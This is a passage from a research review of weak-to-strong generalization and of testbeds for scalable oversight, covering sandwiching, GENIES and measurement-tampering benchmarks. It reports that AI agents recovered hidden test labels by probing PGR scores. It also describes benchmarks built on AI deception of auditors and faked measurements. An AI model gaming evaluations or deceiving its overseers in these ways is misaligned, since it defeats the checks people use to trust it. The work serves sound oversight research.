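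The same approach brought only small improvements on language benchmarks and none on preferences. If a larger size gap between teacher and student lowered PGR, then PGR on language benchmarks should have fallen as the student grew, but it rose. PGR on preferences was low even when the models were close in size. The size gap therefore seems to explain the chess results but not the differences between the tasks.

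The answer format may matter more. A student that rejects a wrong label on a yes-or-no question is automatically right, but on a chess puzzle it can reject the teacher's bad move and choose another bad one. Larger students agreed with their teachers less often on chess too, yet under the weakest teachers they were hardly more accurate than small students. Many of their disagreements must have replaced one wrong move with another. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by asking the models to judge whether a given move is best.

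### Images the student had never seen labelled

The strongest evidence that gains can occur without leakage comes from an image experiment by Burns and colleagues. They used AlexNet to label 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The students were two DINO models, which had learned to represent images without class labels. The researchers froze both DINO models, trained a linear classifier on top of each, and tested on 10,000 other photographs.

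| Student | Teacher | Student accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about half a point, so gains of 4.1 and 7.6 points are not due to chance. The students had never seen the class names, so they couldn't have memorized the answers, and nobody could have prompted them for the answers. As on chess, the stronger student had a lower PGR, but here it was more accurate, and its PGR was lower only because its ceiling was much higher.

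The experiment doesn't rule out shortcuts. Photographs contain them too, such as the grass behind cows, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images. DINO may have represented some backgrounds better than AlexNet did. Jeon and colleagues' DINO student, also taught by AlexNet, did worse than its teacher on most corrupted versions of ImageNet. But in Liu and colleagues' image experiments, students also improved on balanced tests, where following the background doesn't help. These results make it likely that at least part of the gain on images is real.

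### Theories that don't need a shortcut

Several theories predict that a student will beat its teacher even if the data contains no artifacts. In one group, which includes Li and Cai's formula, the student can't fit all of the teacher's mistakes. Oh and colleagues summarize related work on regression, in which the gain grows with how much the student and teacher still disagree after training. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies how the gain depends on regularization, meaning how strongly training pushes each model towards a simple rule.

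These theories predict large gains where the models make different mistakes, whatever the subject. Such differences may become less common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that the mistakes of leading language models have become more similar as the models have improved.

Theory can also predict when weak-to-strong training fails. Somerstep and colleagues assume that a model's answer depends on a hidden concept, such as the way of responding it adopts, and that good training would change how often the model uses each concept. If the teacher's answers are biased, training on them leaves an error that more data can't remove, even if the strong model rewrites the answers first. Somerstep and colleagues prove that a better method exists under their assumptions, but say it is idealized and may not be practical.

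### Overlap between easy and hard patterns

Another theory explains how correct weak labels on some examples can teach the student to solve others. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, divide the features of the data into easy patterns, which both models can use, and hard patterns, which only the strong model can use. What the student learns from an example depends on which patterns it contains:

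| The example contains | The teacher's label | What the student can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Only an easy pattern | Usually right | The easy pattern |
| Both patterns | Usually right | Both patterns |
| Only a hard pattern | Often wrong | Very little |

The examples with both patterns matter most. The teacher labels them correctly by using the easy pattern, but the student also sees the hard pattern with the correct label. It can then apply the hard pattern to examples where the easy one is missing. Suppose 70% of the test examples contain the easy pattern. A teacher that gets 95% of these and 50% of the rest right has an accuracy of 81.5%. A student that matches the teacher on the examples with the easy pattern and gets 90% of the rest right scores 93.5%, even though the teacher's labels for the rest were no better than guesses.

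Shin and colleagues also prove a bound on the student's error for examples with only a hard pattern. The bound is lower than the teacher's error rate on those examples, $\varepsilon$, by

$$\rho = 2c\,\varepsilon\,(1 - d_{\text{both}} - u) - d_{\text{hard}}$$

Among correctly labelled examples that contain both patterns, $d_{\text{both}}$ is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and $u$ is the share on which small changes can too easily alter the student's answer. The number $c$ measures how closely these examples resemble the mislabelled hard ones. The term $d_{\text{hard}}$ is how often the student and teacher disagree on examples with only the hard pattern. If $c = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.4$, $d_{\text{both}} = u = 0.05$ and $d_{\text{hard}} = 0.4$, then $\rho$ is about 0.18, so the student's error is at most 22%, compared with the teacher's 40%. If $c$ is 0.5 instead, $\rho$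 is negative and the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Real examples don't come with their patterns marked, so the researchers estimated which ones contained both:

1. They set aside the examples on which the teacher had low confidence, treating them as having only a hard pattern.
2. They compared the model's representations of the other examples with those of the examples they had set aside.
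3. They treated the most similar ones as containing both patterns.

The experiments used the same teacher and student as EleutherAI's replication, on 19 of its datasets. For each dataset, the share of examples with both patterns ranged from 0% to 100% across training sets. Student accuracy generally rose with that share, but by different amounts across datasets. The student approached the ceiling on Amazon Polarity, a set of product reviews, stayed closer to its teacher's accuracy on DREAM, and gained little on QuaRTz, where the method found few suitable examples.

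Part of this result may simply come from cleaner labels. Examples on which the teacher has low confidence count as lacking the overlap, so raising the share of overlapping examples also removes many labels that are likely to be wrong. That would probably improve students even if the hard patterns played no role. The researchers' artificial data is better evidence for the mechanism, because they knew which patterns each example contained. Most of the gain on that data came from test examples with only a hard pattern, as the theory predicts.

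### Can one of the patterns be a shortcut?

This theory doesn't require either pattern to be the intended concept. The easy pattern could be a shortcut, such as treating negation as a sign of contradiction. The teacher would then correctly label many contradictions that contain "never", and the student could learn from them how the meanings of the two sentences conflict. The student could then recognize contradictions without a negation, which would be a real gain even though the teacher relied on a shortcut.

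But the theory doesn't separately treat conflicting examples, in which the easy pattern is present and points to the wrong answer. The teacher would label the sentence about the closed shop a contradiction, probably with high confidence. A student that had learned both patterns might follow either one, and we couldn't tell which from its gain on sentences without a negation.

The hard pattern could also be the shortcut. A small teacher might score HellaSwag's endings by crude signs of whether they fit the description, while a large student also detects the style of machine-written text. Whenever the teacher's label is right, the student is trained to pick the correct answer over wrong endings in that style. It could then use style to outscore its teacher, as the theory predicts, without getting better at predicting what happens next.

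Shin and colleagues' method finds overlapping examples using only the teacher's confidence and the similarity of the representations, so it can't distinguish these cases. Researchers could distinguish them by training students on data with high and low overlap, then testing the students on examples where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. If more overlap raised accuracy on the ordinary test but lowered it on these examples, the hard pattern would probably be the shortcut.

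## What properties should a testbed for oversight have?

A testbed is a fixed set of tasks, data, models and scores on which researchers compare supervision methods. Public benchmarks were convenient for the first weak-to-strong experiments, but a high performance gap recovered (PGR) on them can come from a shortcut, from answers the student saw in pretraining, or from knowledge that a short prompt would have drawn out. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations with a task chosen for the purpose.

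In an appendix on method, Burns and colleagues argue that, as a general standard, results shouldn't depend on assumptions that will stop holding for more capable models. A testbed must also produce a score that researchers can interpret now. Most of the requirements below serve one of these aims but make the other somewhat harder to meet.

### Labels, gap and teacher

Every score in a weak-to-strong experiment depends on the answer key, and even a few wrong labels can badly distort scores on the conflicting examples. Suppose a shortcut fails on 200 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and 1% of the labels are wrong at random. About 98 of the 9,800 agreeing examples then have the wrong label, which makes them look like conflicting ones. With the 198 conflicting examples whose labels are correct, that makes 296 apparent conflicts, and about a third of them are labelling errors, where a model's correct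 answer is marked wrong.

Two experts can check the answer key by relabeling a random sample without seeing the existing labels, then doing the same for a separate sample of conflicting examples. A program that verifies answers would take less expert time, but few tasks allow one.

The teacher and the ceiling also have to be far enough apart for PGR to mean something. If the student is about 75% accurate, these are the test sizes needed for a 95% margin of error of 0.2 in PGR, counting only the sampling error in the student's score:

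| Gap between teacher and ceiling | Test questions needed |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 200 |
| 10 points | 1,800 |
| 5 points | 7,200 |

Measuring PGR separately on the conflicting examples requires enough of them, and most benchmarks don't have enough. Researchers can widen the gap by using a weaker teacher, but the teacher still has to do better than guessing. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a teacher with 50% accuracy gives the student no overall indication of which answer is right, so any gain comes from the student itself. On 1,000 questions, a score below about 53% is compatible with guessing. Wen and colleagues chose their two models because they wanted a large gap, a teacher that beat chance on every task, and models small enough to train quickly.

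A testbed should include a teacher that always follows the shortcut, along with teachers that follow it less often. A teacher that always follows the shortcut gets every conflicting example wrong, which is the hardest case for a supervision method. Requiring the teacher to beat chance on the conflicting examples as well would exclude this case.

### Errors with a pattern

Human supervisors tend to repeat the same kinds of mistakes, and a capable model can learn to predict them. Anthropic's *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions* (2025) compares this to a student who learns which flawed answers a less intelligent teacher will grade highly. It calls such errors the most challenging case for oversight and proposes testbeds built in four steps:

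1. Start with a reward that scores the task correctly, and add systematic errors to it.
2. Make sure the student understands the errors, for example by explaining some of them in its prompt.
3. Train the student on the faulty reward, possibly with a method meant to compensate for the errors.
4. Evaluate the student with the correct reward.

Step 2 deals with a known weakness of the 2023 experiments, where the students had no special practice in predicting a smaller model's mistakes.

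Researchers can check whether the pattern of a teacher's errors matters by training a second student on correct labels, with enough of them flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy. If this student and the one trained on the teacher's labels do equally well, the teacher's errors are acting like random noise and the testbed is too easy. Burns and colleagues point out that it is trivial to find kinds of error that students overcome, including random ones, but that these are very unlike the errors people will make.

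Errors that researchers invent may not resemble human ones. Using real people would avoid this problem, but it is slow and expensive. Burns and colleagues suggest a spot check, in which third-grade children supervise the strongest current models and researchers see whether the results look similar. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers questions that no single expert can fully verify. Its specialists rule out wrong answers instead of naming the right one, so their labels are incomplete in a way that a small model's are not.

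### Misleading features in the test data

A known shortcut should predict the test labels no better than guessing. A yes-or-no cue, such as the presence of a negation, should therefore be equally common among examples of each label. Researchers can check this by training a classifier on only the known cues and confirming that it scores 50% on the test.

Balancing the test requires many more examples as the list of cues grows. One binary cue and a binary label make four groups of examples, and five cues make 64. At 100 examples per group, a test with five cues needs 6,400 examples, and people would have to write many of the rarer combinations by hand.

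Researchers can't balance a cue they haven't noticed, so some of the test data should come from a process that differs in whatever produced the artifact. For example, solutions by human programmers might have exposed the authorship shortcut in Wen and colleagues' coding data. To check whether the new process is different enough, researchers can train a partial-input baseline on the original data and run it on the new data. If it still beats guessing, the new data probably contain some of the same cues.

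New data usually differs in difficulty as well, which affects all three models. It also makes it unclear which data the ceiling should train on, because a ceiling trained on the original data may share the shortcut, while one trained on the new data has an advantage the student never had. Reporting both ceilings is safest and requires one more training run.

### Knowledge that isn't plainly in pretraining

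If the strong model saw the answers, or many similar ones, in pretraining, weak labels can elicit good performance more easily. Prompting the student before it is trained on the weak labels gives a rough estimate of how much ability is left for them to elicit. Researchers can also use questions written after the model's pretraining ended, or generate new ones with a program.

This requirement can't be absolute, because the labels have nothing to elicit from a student that learned nothing relevant in pretraining. Ideally, the model would have the ability the task requires, but its training text wouldn't show people exercising it. The image experiment with AlexNet and DINO comes close to this. Text tasks that meet this standard are hard to find, and it is harder to prove that one qualifies. Anthropic's recommendations suggest comparing weak-to-strong gains on tasks that appear in training data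 with gains on tasks that are new to the model, which would at least measure how much that difference matters.

### Several tasks, and some that stay hidden

A method can happen to suit one dataset, so a testbed needs several unrelated tasks, and researchers should keep some of them out of development entirely. Hiding only the labels may not be enough. Wen and colleagues' agents recovered some hidden test labels by submitting both possible answers to a question and checking which gave the higher PGR. Limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

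It is safer for someone else to score the finished method once on the hidden tasks. But a hidden task loses much of its value after its first use, because researchers will adjust their next method to the result.

### Should a testbed remove its shortcuts?

A testbed should still contain some misleading features, because real supervision is full of them. Canavan and colleagues also tested unsupervised methods on sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious. The methods did poorly even when the two kinds were equally common, partly because of irrelevant features such as the length of the answer. A method that works only on data without such features would be of little use for detecting malicious commands.

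Removing shortcuts from a finished dataset doesn't always work. Shao deleted the largest group of high-risk examples from the artificial version of HotpotQA, and models then lost more accuracy on shifted data than before.

The alternative is to keep the misleading features, record which examples contain them, and measure how much each model relies on them. This is easiest when researchers can add the cue themselves, such as a sentence with someone's opinion or a change of style. They can then show the model the same examples with and without it:

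$$\text{reliance} = P(\text{"yes"} \mid \text{cue added}) - P(\text{"yes"} \mid \text{cue absent})$$

If a student answers "yes" to 50% of the examples without the cue and 62% with it, its reliance on the cue is 12 percentage points. Everything else about the examples is the same, so the cue must have caused the change. For cues that are part of the meaning, like negation, researchers can only compare examples where the cue agrees with the correct label to examples where it conflicts, and these may also differ in difficulty.

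Researchers can interpret a student's reliance on cues better if they also measure it for the teacher and the ceiling. A reliance of 12 points is an improvement if the teacher's is 40, but if the teacher's is 2, the student has learned to rely on cues more than its teacher does. A testbed could include a clean test to measure the student's ability and a realistic test with labelled cues to measure how it responds when they are misleading.

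Trustworthy labels conflict with realism in a different way. If experts can reliably label a task, people can supervise it, so it isn't an example of the problem that weak-to-strong methods are supposed to solve. Testbeds usually address this by using supervisors who are worse at the task than the experts, such as small models or people who lack knowledge or time.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the version with people in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers pick a task on which a model's ability is "sandwiched" between that of a less able group of people and that of a group of experts. The less able group then has to get the model to perform as well as if the experts had trained it. In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers train a model to write short programs, and people who can't code then try to match the result. In another, the supervisors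 of a translation model know only one of the two languages.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model, without help from experts or anything experts have written, until they are convinced it performs well. The experts then judge the result. In the outer loop, researchers revise the method and try again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, since nobody will be able to check the answers when the model is better than every expert.

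Their own experiment was simpler. The participants could only chat with the model, which had 52 billion parameters, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The tasks were MMLU and QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, while reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
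| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With unaided people as the teacher and experts as the ceiling, people using the model recovered 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. But accepting the model's best answers would have recovered 26% and 41%, so much of the gain would have required no judgement from them. Sandwiching studies should therefore compare their results with what people would score by accepting the model's answers.

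Sandwiching is the only design here with real human errors, but it is hard to run, as this experiment shows. Each task had five participants and 100 questions per condition. The researchers excluded one participant from each task for doing too well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because the design doesn't work if the supervisor outperforms the model. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help fails. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

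Participants were also sometimes confidently wrong. When their combined answer on MMLU had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Some had believed the model when it made plausible but false claims they couldn't check.

Sandwiching doesn't by itself protect against shortcuts. Balepur and colleagues found that language models can often beat guessing on MMLU without seeing the questions. If the model's advice drew on clues in the answer choices, those clues would raise the participants' scores too.

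### GENIES

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, instead use correct training labels and change the test data. They train a model to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, using a dataset that people can label reliably, and test it on another that stands in for tasks people can't judge. They built 69 such pairs of datasets and made the 15 hardest into a benchmark.

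Some pairs cover two very different subjects, such as programming and US history. Others target a particular mistake. In one, the better response is always shorter during training and always longer in the test. In another, the test instructions offer the responder $100 to disobey.

On one of the very different pairs, LLaMA-30B was trained to judge answers to Python problems and was 84% accurate on US history. Someone who tested only such pairs might conclude that the model had learned what following an instruction means. But on a targeted pair, models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response when the instruction offered $100 for it. Larger models did better on the very different pairs but, on average, no better on the targeted ones.

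Clymer and colleagues found a simple rule that predicted a trained model's behavior better than the intended concept did. The rule picks the response whose text the pretrained model predicts better. The trained model agreed with the rule on 70% of test examples and was right on 66%. The researchers found only weak evidence that the model had learned the rule from training data in which better responses were also more predictable. If it had, its mistakes should have matched the rule's most closely after training on data where the rule worked best, but the correlation was only 0.2. They suggest that features common in pretraining text may be more salient to the model, though they consider their evidence weak. If they are right, balancing the training labels can't remove the influence of every misleading feature, because some of that influence comes from pretraining.

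Their main score allows for what the model can do before training. If $S$ is its accuracy after training on the first dataset, $Z$ the accuracy of the rule above, which needs no training, and $T$ the best accuracy after training on the test task itself, then

$$\text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S-Z}{T}$$

Unlike PGR, this measure excludes accuracy that was available without training. A model that reaches $T$ scores only $(T-Z)/T$, so the maximum is below 100%. On the 15 benchmark pairs, it was about 48%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 4%. The best method, which reads a direction from the model's internal activations, scored 12%, and on 6 of the 15 pairs it was close to guessing or worse. When both methods were trained and tested on the same kind of data, fine-tuning was more accurate (94% against 86%), so a researcher who compared them only that way would have picked the method that did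 worse on the benchmark.

Two details of the design are worth copying. The researchers calculated $T$ on cleaned versions of some datasets to keep it from rewarding shortcuts, since certain prompts in the original sycophancy data revealed the answer. They also limited this training to 650 examples, to draw out existing abilities rather than teach new ones.

GENIES meets the requirement for different test data better than any other design here. It contains no faulty teacher, though, and all of its tasks are within human ability. Language models also wrote much of the data. When an undergraduate checked samples from seven datasets, the average agreement with the labels was 94%, but on one dataset it was only 61%. (That one asks which of two Reddit comments got more upvotes.)

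### Faked measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), the teacher is a set of measurements that can be faked. In the simplest of the paper's four datasets, each example is a short Python program that starts with a diamond in a vault. A robber and a protector then act on the vault, and the program takes three measurements of its contents: the greatest shine, the greatest hardness and a printed list. In some examples the diamond is gone, but the code has replaced it with something just as hard and changed the other two readings, so all three measurements wrongly indicate a diamond.

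The student trains on the measurements and has to detect whether the diamond is really there. Its training can also use the fact that one part of the data, the trusted set, contains no fakes. The score is the probability that the student ranks a randomly chosen real diamond above a randomly chosen fake one, using only examples where every measurement indicates a diamond. A student that predicted the measurements perfectly would rate all of these examples equally and score 50%, whereas ordinary accuracy would reward it for imitating the measurements.

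Roger and colleagues kept fakes rare in training, at 10% of the untrusted examples, but made them 40% of the test set. This makes the student's problem realistic while leaving enough conflicting examples to measure. The ceiling's training data also contained 40% fakes, so it provided plenty of evidence against trusting the measurements.

The other datasets contain rewritten texts, programs that can pass their tests without being correct, and stories about an AI system that may deceive its auditors. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamonds, but none closed much of the gap on the programs. On the stories, a probe trained on the trusted examples tended to rank fakes above real successes. A student trained on easy examples with good labels can therefore rank hard examples in the wrong order.

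The researchers acknowledge that the diamond data is artificial and that its templates may create patterns real data wouldn't have. They also acknowledge that the correct labels for the stories are GPT-4's opinions, so a model could get them right just by being asked. For this reason, they fine-tune models instead of prompting them. When a model knows more than people do, the researchers expect a prompt to elicit whether people would think there is a diamond. Burns and colleagues prefer fine-tuning for similar reasons.

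### How the designs compare

The table compares these designs with two from 2026 and with Anthropic's proposal. The last column gives the most important requirement each one does not meet.

| Design | Task | Teacher | Measure | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions, long stories | People short of knowledge or time | Accuracy of people using the model | Tasks unlike the pretraining data |
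| Clymer and colleagues | Which response follows an instruction | Correct labels on a different dataset | Gain over an untrained rule | Faulty labels |
| Roger and colleagues | Whether an outcome is real | Measurements that can be wrong together | Ranking of real above fake | Human errors |
| *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions* | Any task with a correct reward | That reward with added errors | Score on the correct reward | A specific task and dataset |
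| Wen and colleagues | Chat preferences, math, code | A small language model | PGR on two kinds of test data | Math and code tests without the training data's patterns |
| Canavan and colleagues | Judging truth and other properties | None, or correct labels on an easy task | Accuracy on the intended concept and a competing one | Weak labels |

Nobody has combined these strengths in one testbed. Canavan and colleagues' datasets would be a convenient place to start because each intended concept already has a known competing feature. Researchers would need to add teachers that follow that feature to different degrees. In November 2025, Anthropic described a varied collection of deliberately dishonest models for testing lie detection and ways of eliciting honesty. This work addresses a related problem, in which the model may know the answer but give a different one.

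Burns and colleagues list further goals that none of these designs fully meets. They want to move from classification to complicated tasks where the model generates text or code. They also want to know whether a student with a high PGR still gives good judgements when another model trains to maximize its approval. Clymer and colleagues likewise say that a good average on their own benchmark isn't enough, because training will push the model toward the cases where the judge is wrong.

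### Validating a method when no correct labels exist

A testbed has correct labels that the intended application lacks. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. An inadequate method could keep failing at this task without anyone finding out until the consequences were serious.

Burns and colleagues suggest three properties of a good student that might be measurable without labels. It should disagree with the teacher when the teacher is wrong, use a concept that is salient to the model, and give answers that are consistent with each other. These are sensible goals, but a student that follows a shortcut can appear to have all three. If it has learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction and its teacher hasn't, it will disagree with the teacher, use a very salient feature and apply it with perfect consistency.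 Li and Cai prove that no general solution can rely on predictions alone.

The remaining argument is by analogy. Clymer and colleagues compare their benchmark to a wind tunnel, which tests aircraft parts in conditions that only approximate flight. The argument is stronger if the results hold when the conditions change, so Burns and colleagues recommend listing an experiment's assumptions and varying them one at a time. They also think a method should be of some use today, although that isn't sufficient. As researchers learn what future models are like, Burns and colleagues think they should revise their testbeds.

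For shortcuts, the conditions to vary are how often the teacher follows the shortcut, how salient the shortcut is and how many examples conflict with it. Varying them could show, for example, that a method helps only when the teacher is right on half of the conflicting examples. Knowing this limit is more useful than one high score, because nobody can check in the real application whether that assumption holds.

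### Checks before reporting a PGR

The following protocol is a suggestion that puts these checks in a workable order. Most steps are cheap compared with training the models.

1. **Write down the intended concept** in a sentence, along with the assumptions that may fail for stronger models.
2. **Check the labels.** Have experts relabel a random sample and a separate sample of conflicting examples.
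3. **Report four accuracies with their margins of error:** teacher, untrained student with a prompt, trained student and ceiling. Leave PGR out if the gap between teacher and ceiling is less than ten times the standard error of the student's accuracy. Its margin of error would be more than 0.2.
4. **Look for shortcuts.** Run partial-input baselines at the size of the teacher and of the student. Swap the questions or evidence between examples, and repeat any result near zero with a stronger model. Shao recommends at least 20 random swaps.
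5. **Train a control student** on correct labels with random flips, at the teacher's accuracy, to see whether the pattern of the teacher's errors matters.
6. **Separate the results** for agreeing and conflicting examples, or measure reliance directly by adding and removing the cue.
7. **Test on data from a different process,** after confirming that the shortcuts from step 4 fail there.
8. **Fix the method and its settings,** then have someone else score it once on tasks that played no part in development. Report how many methods came before it and whether correct labels helped to choose between them.
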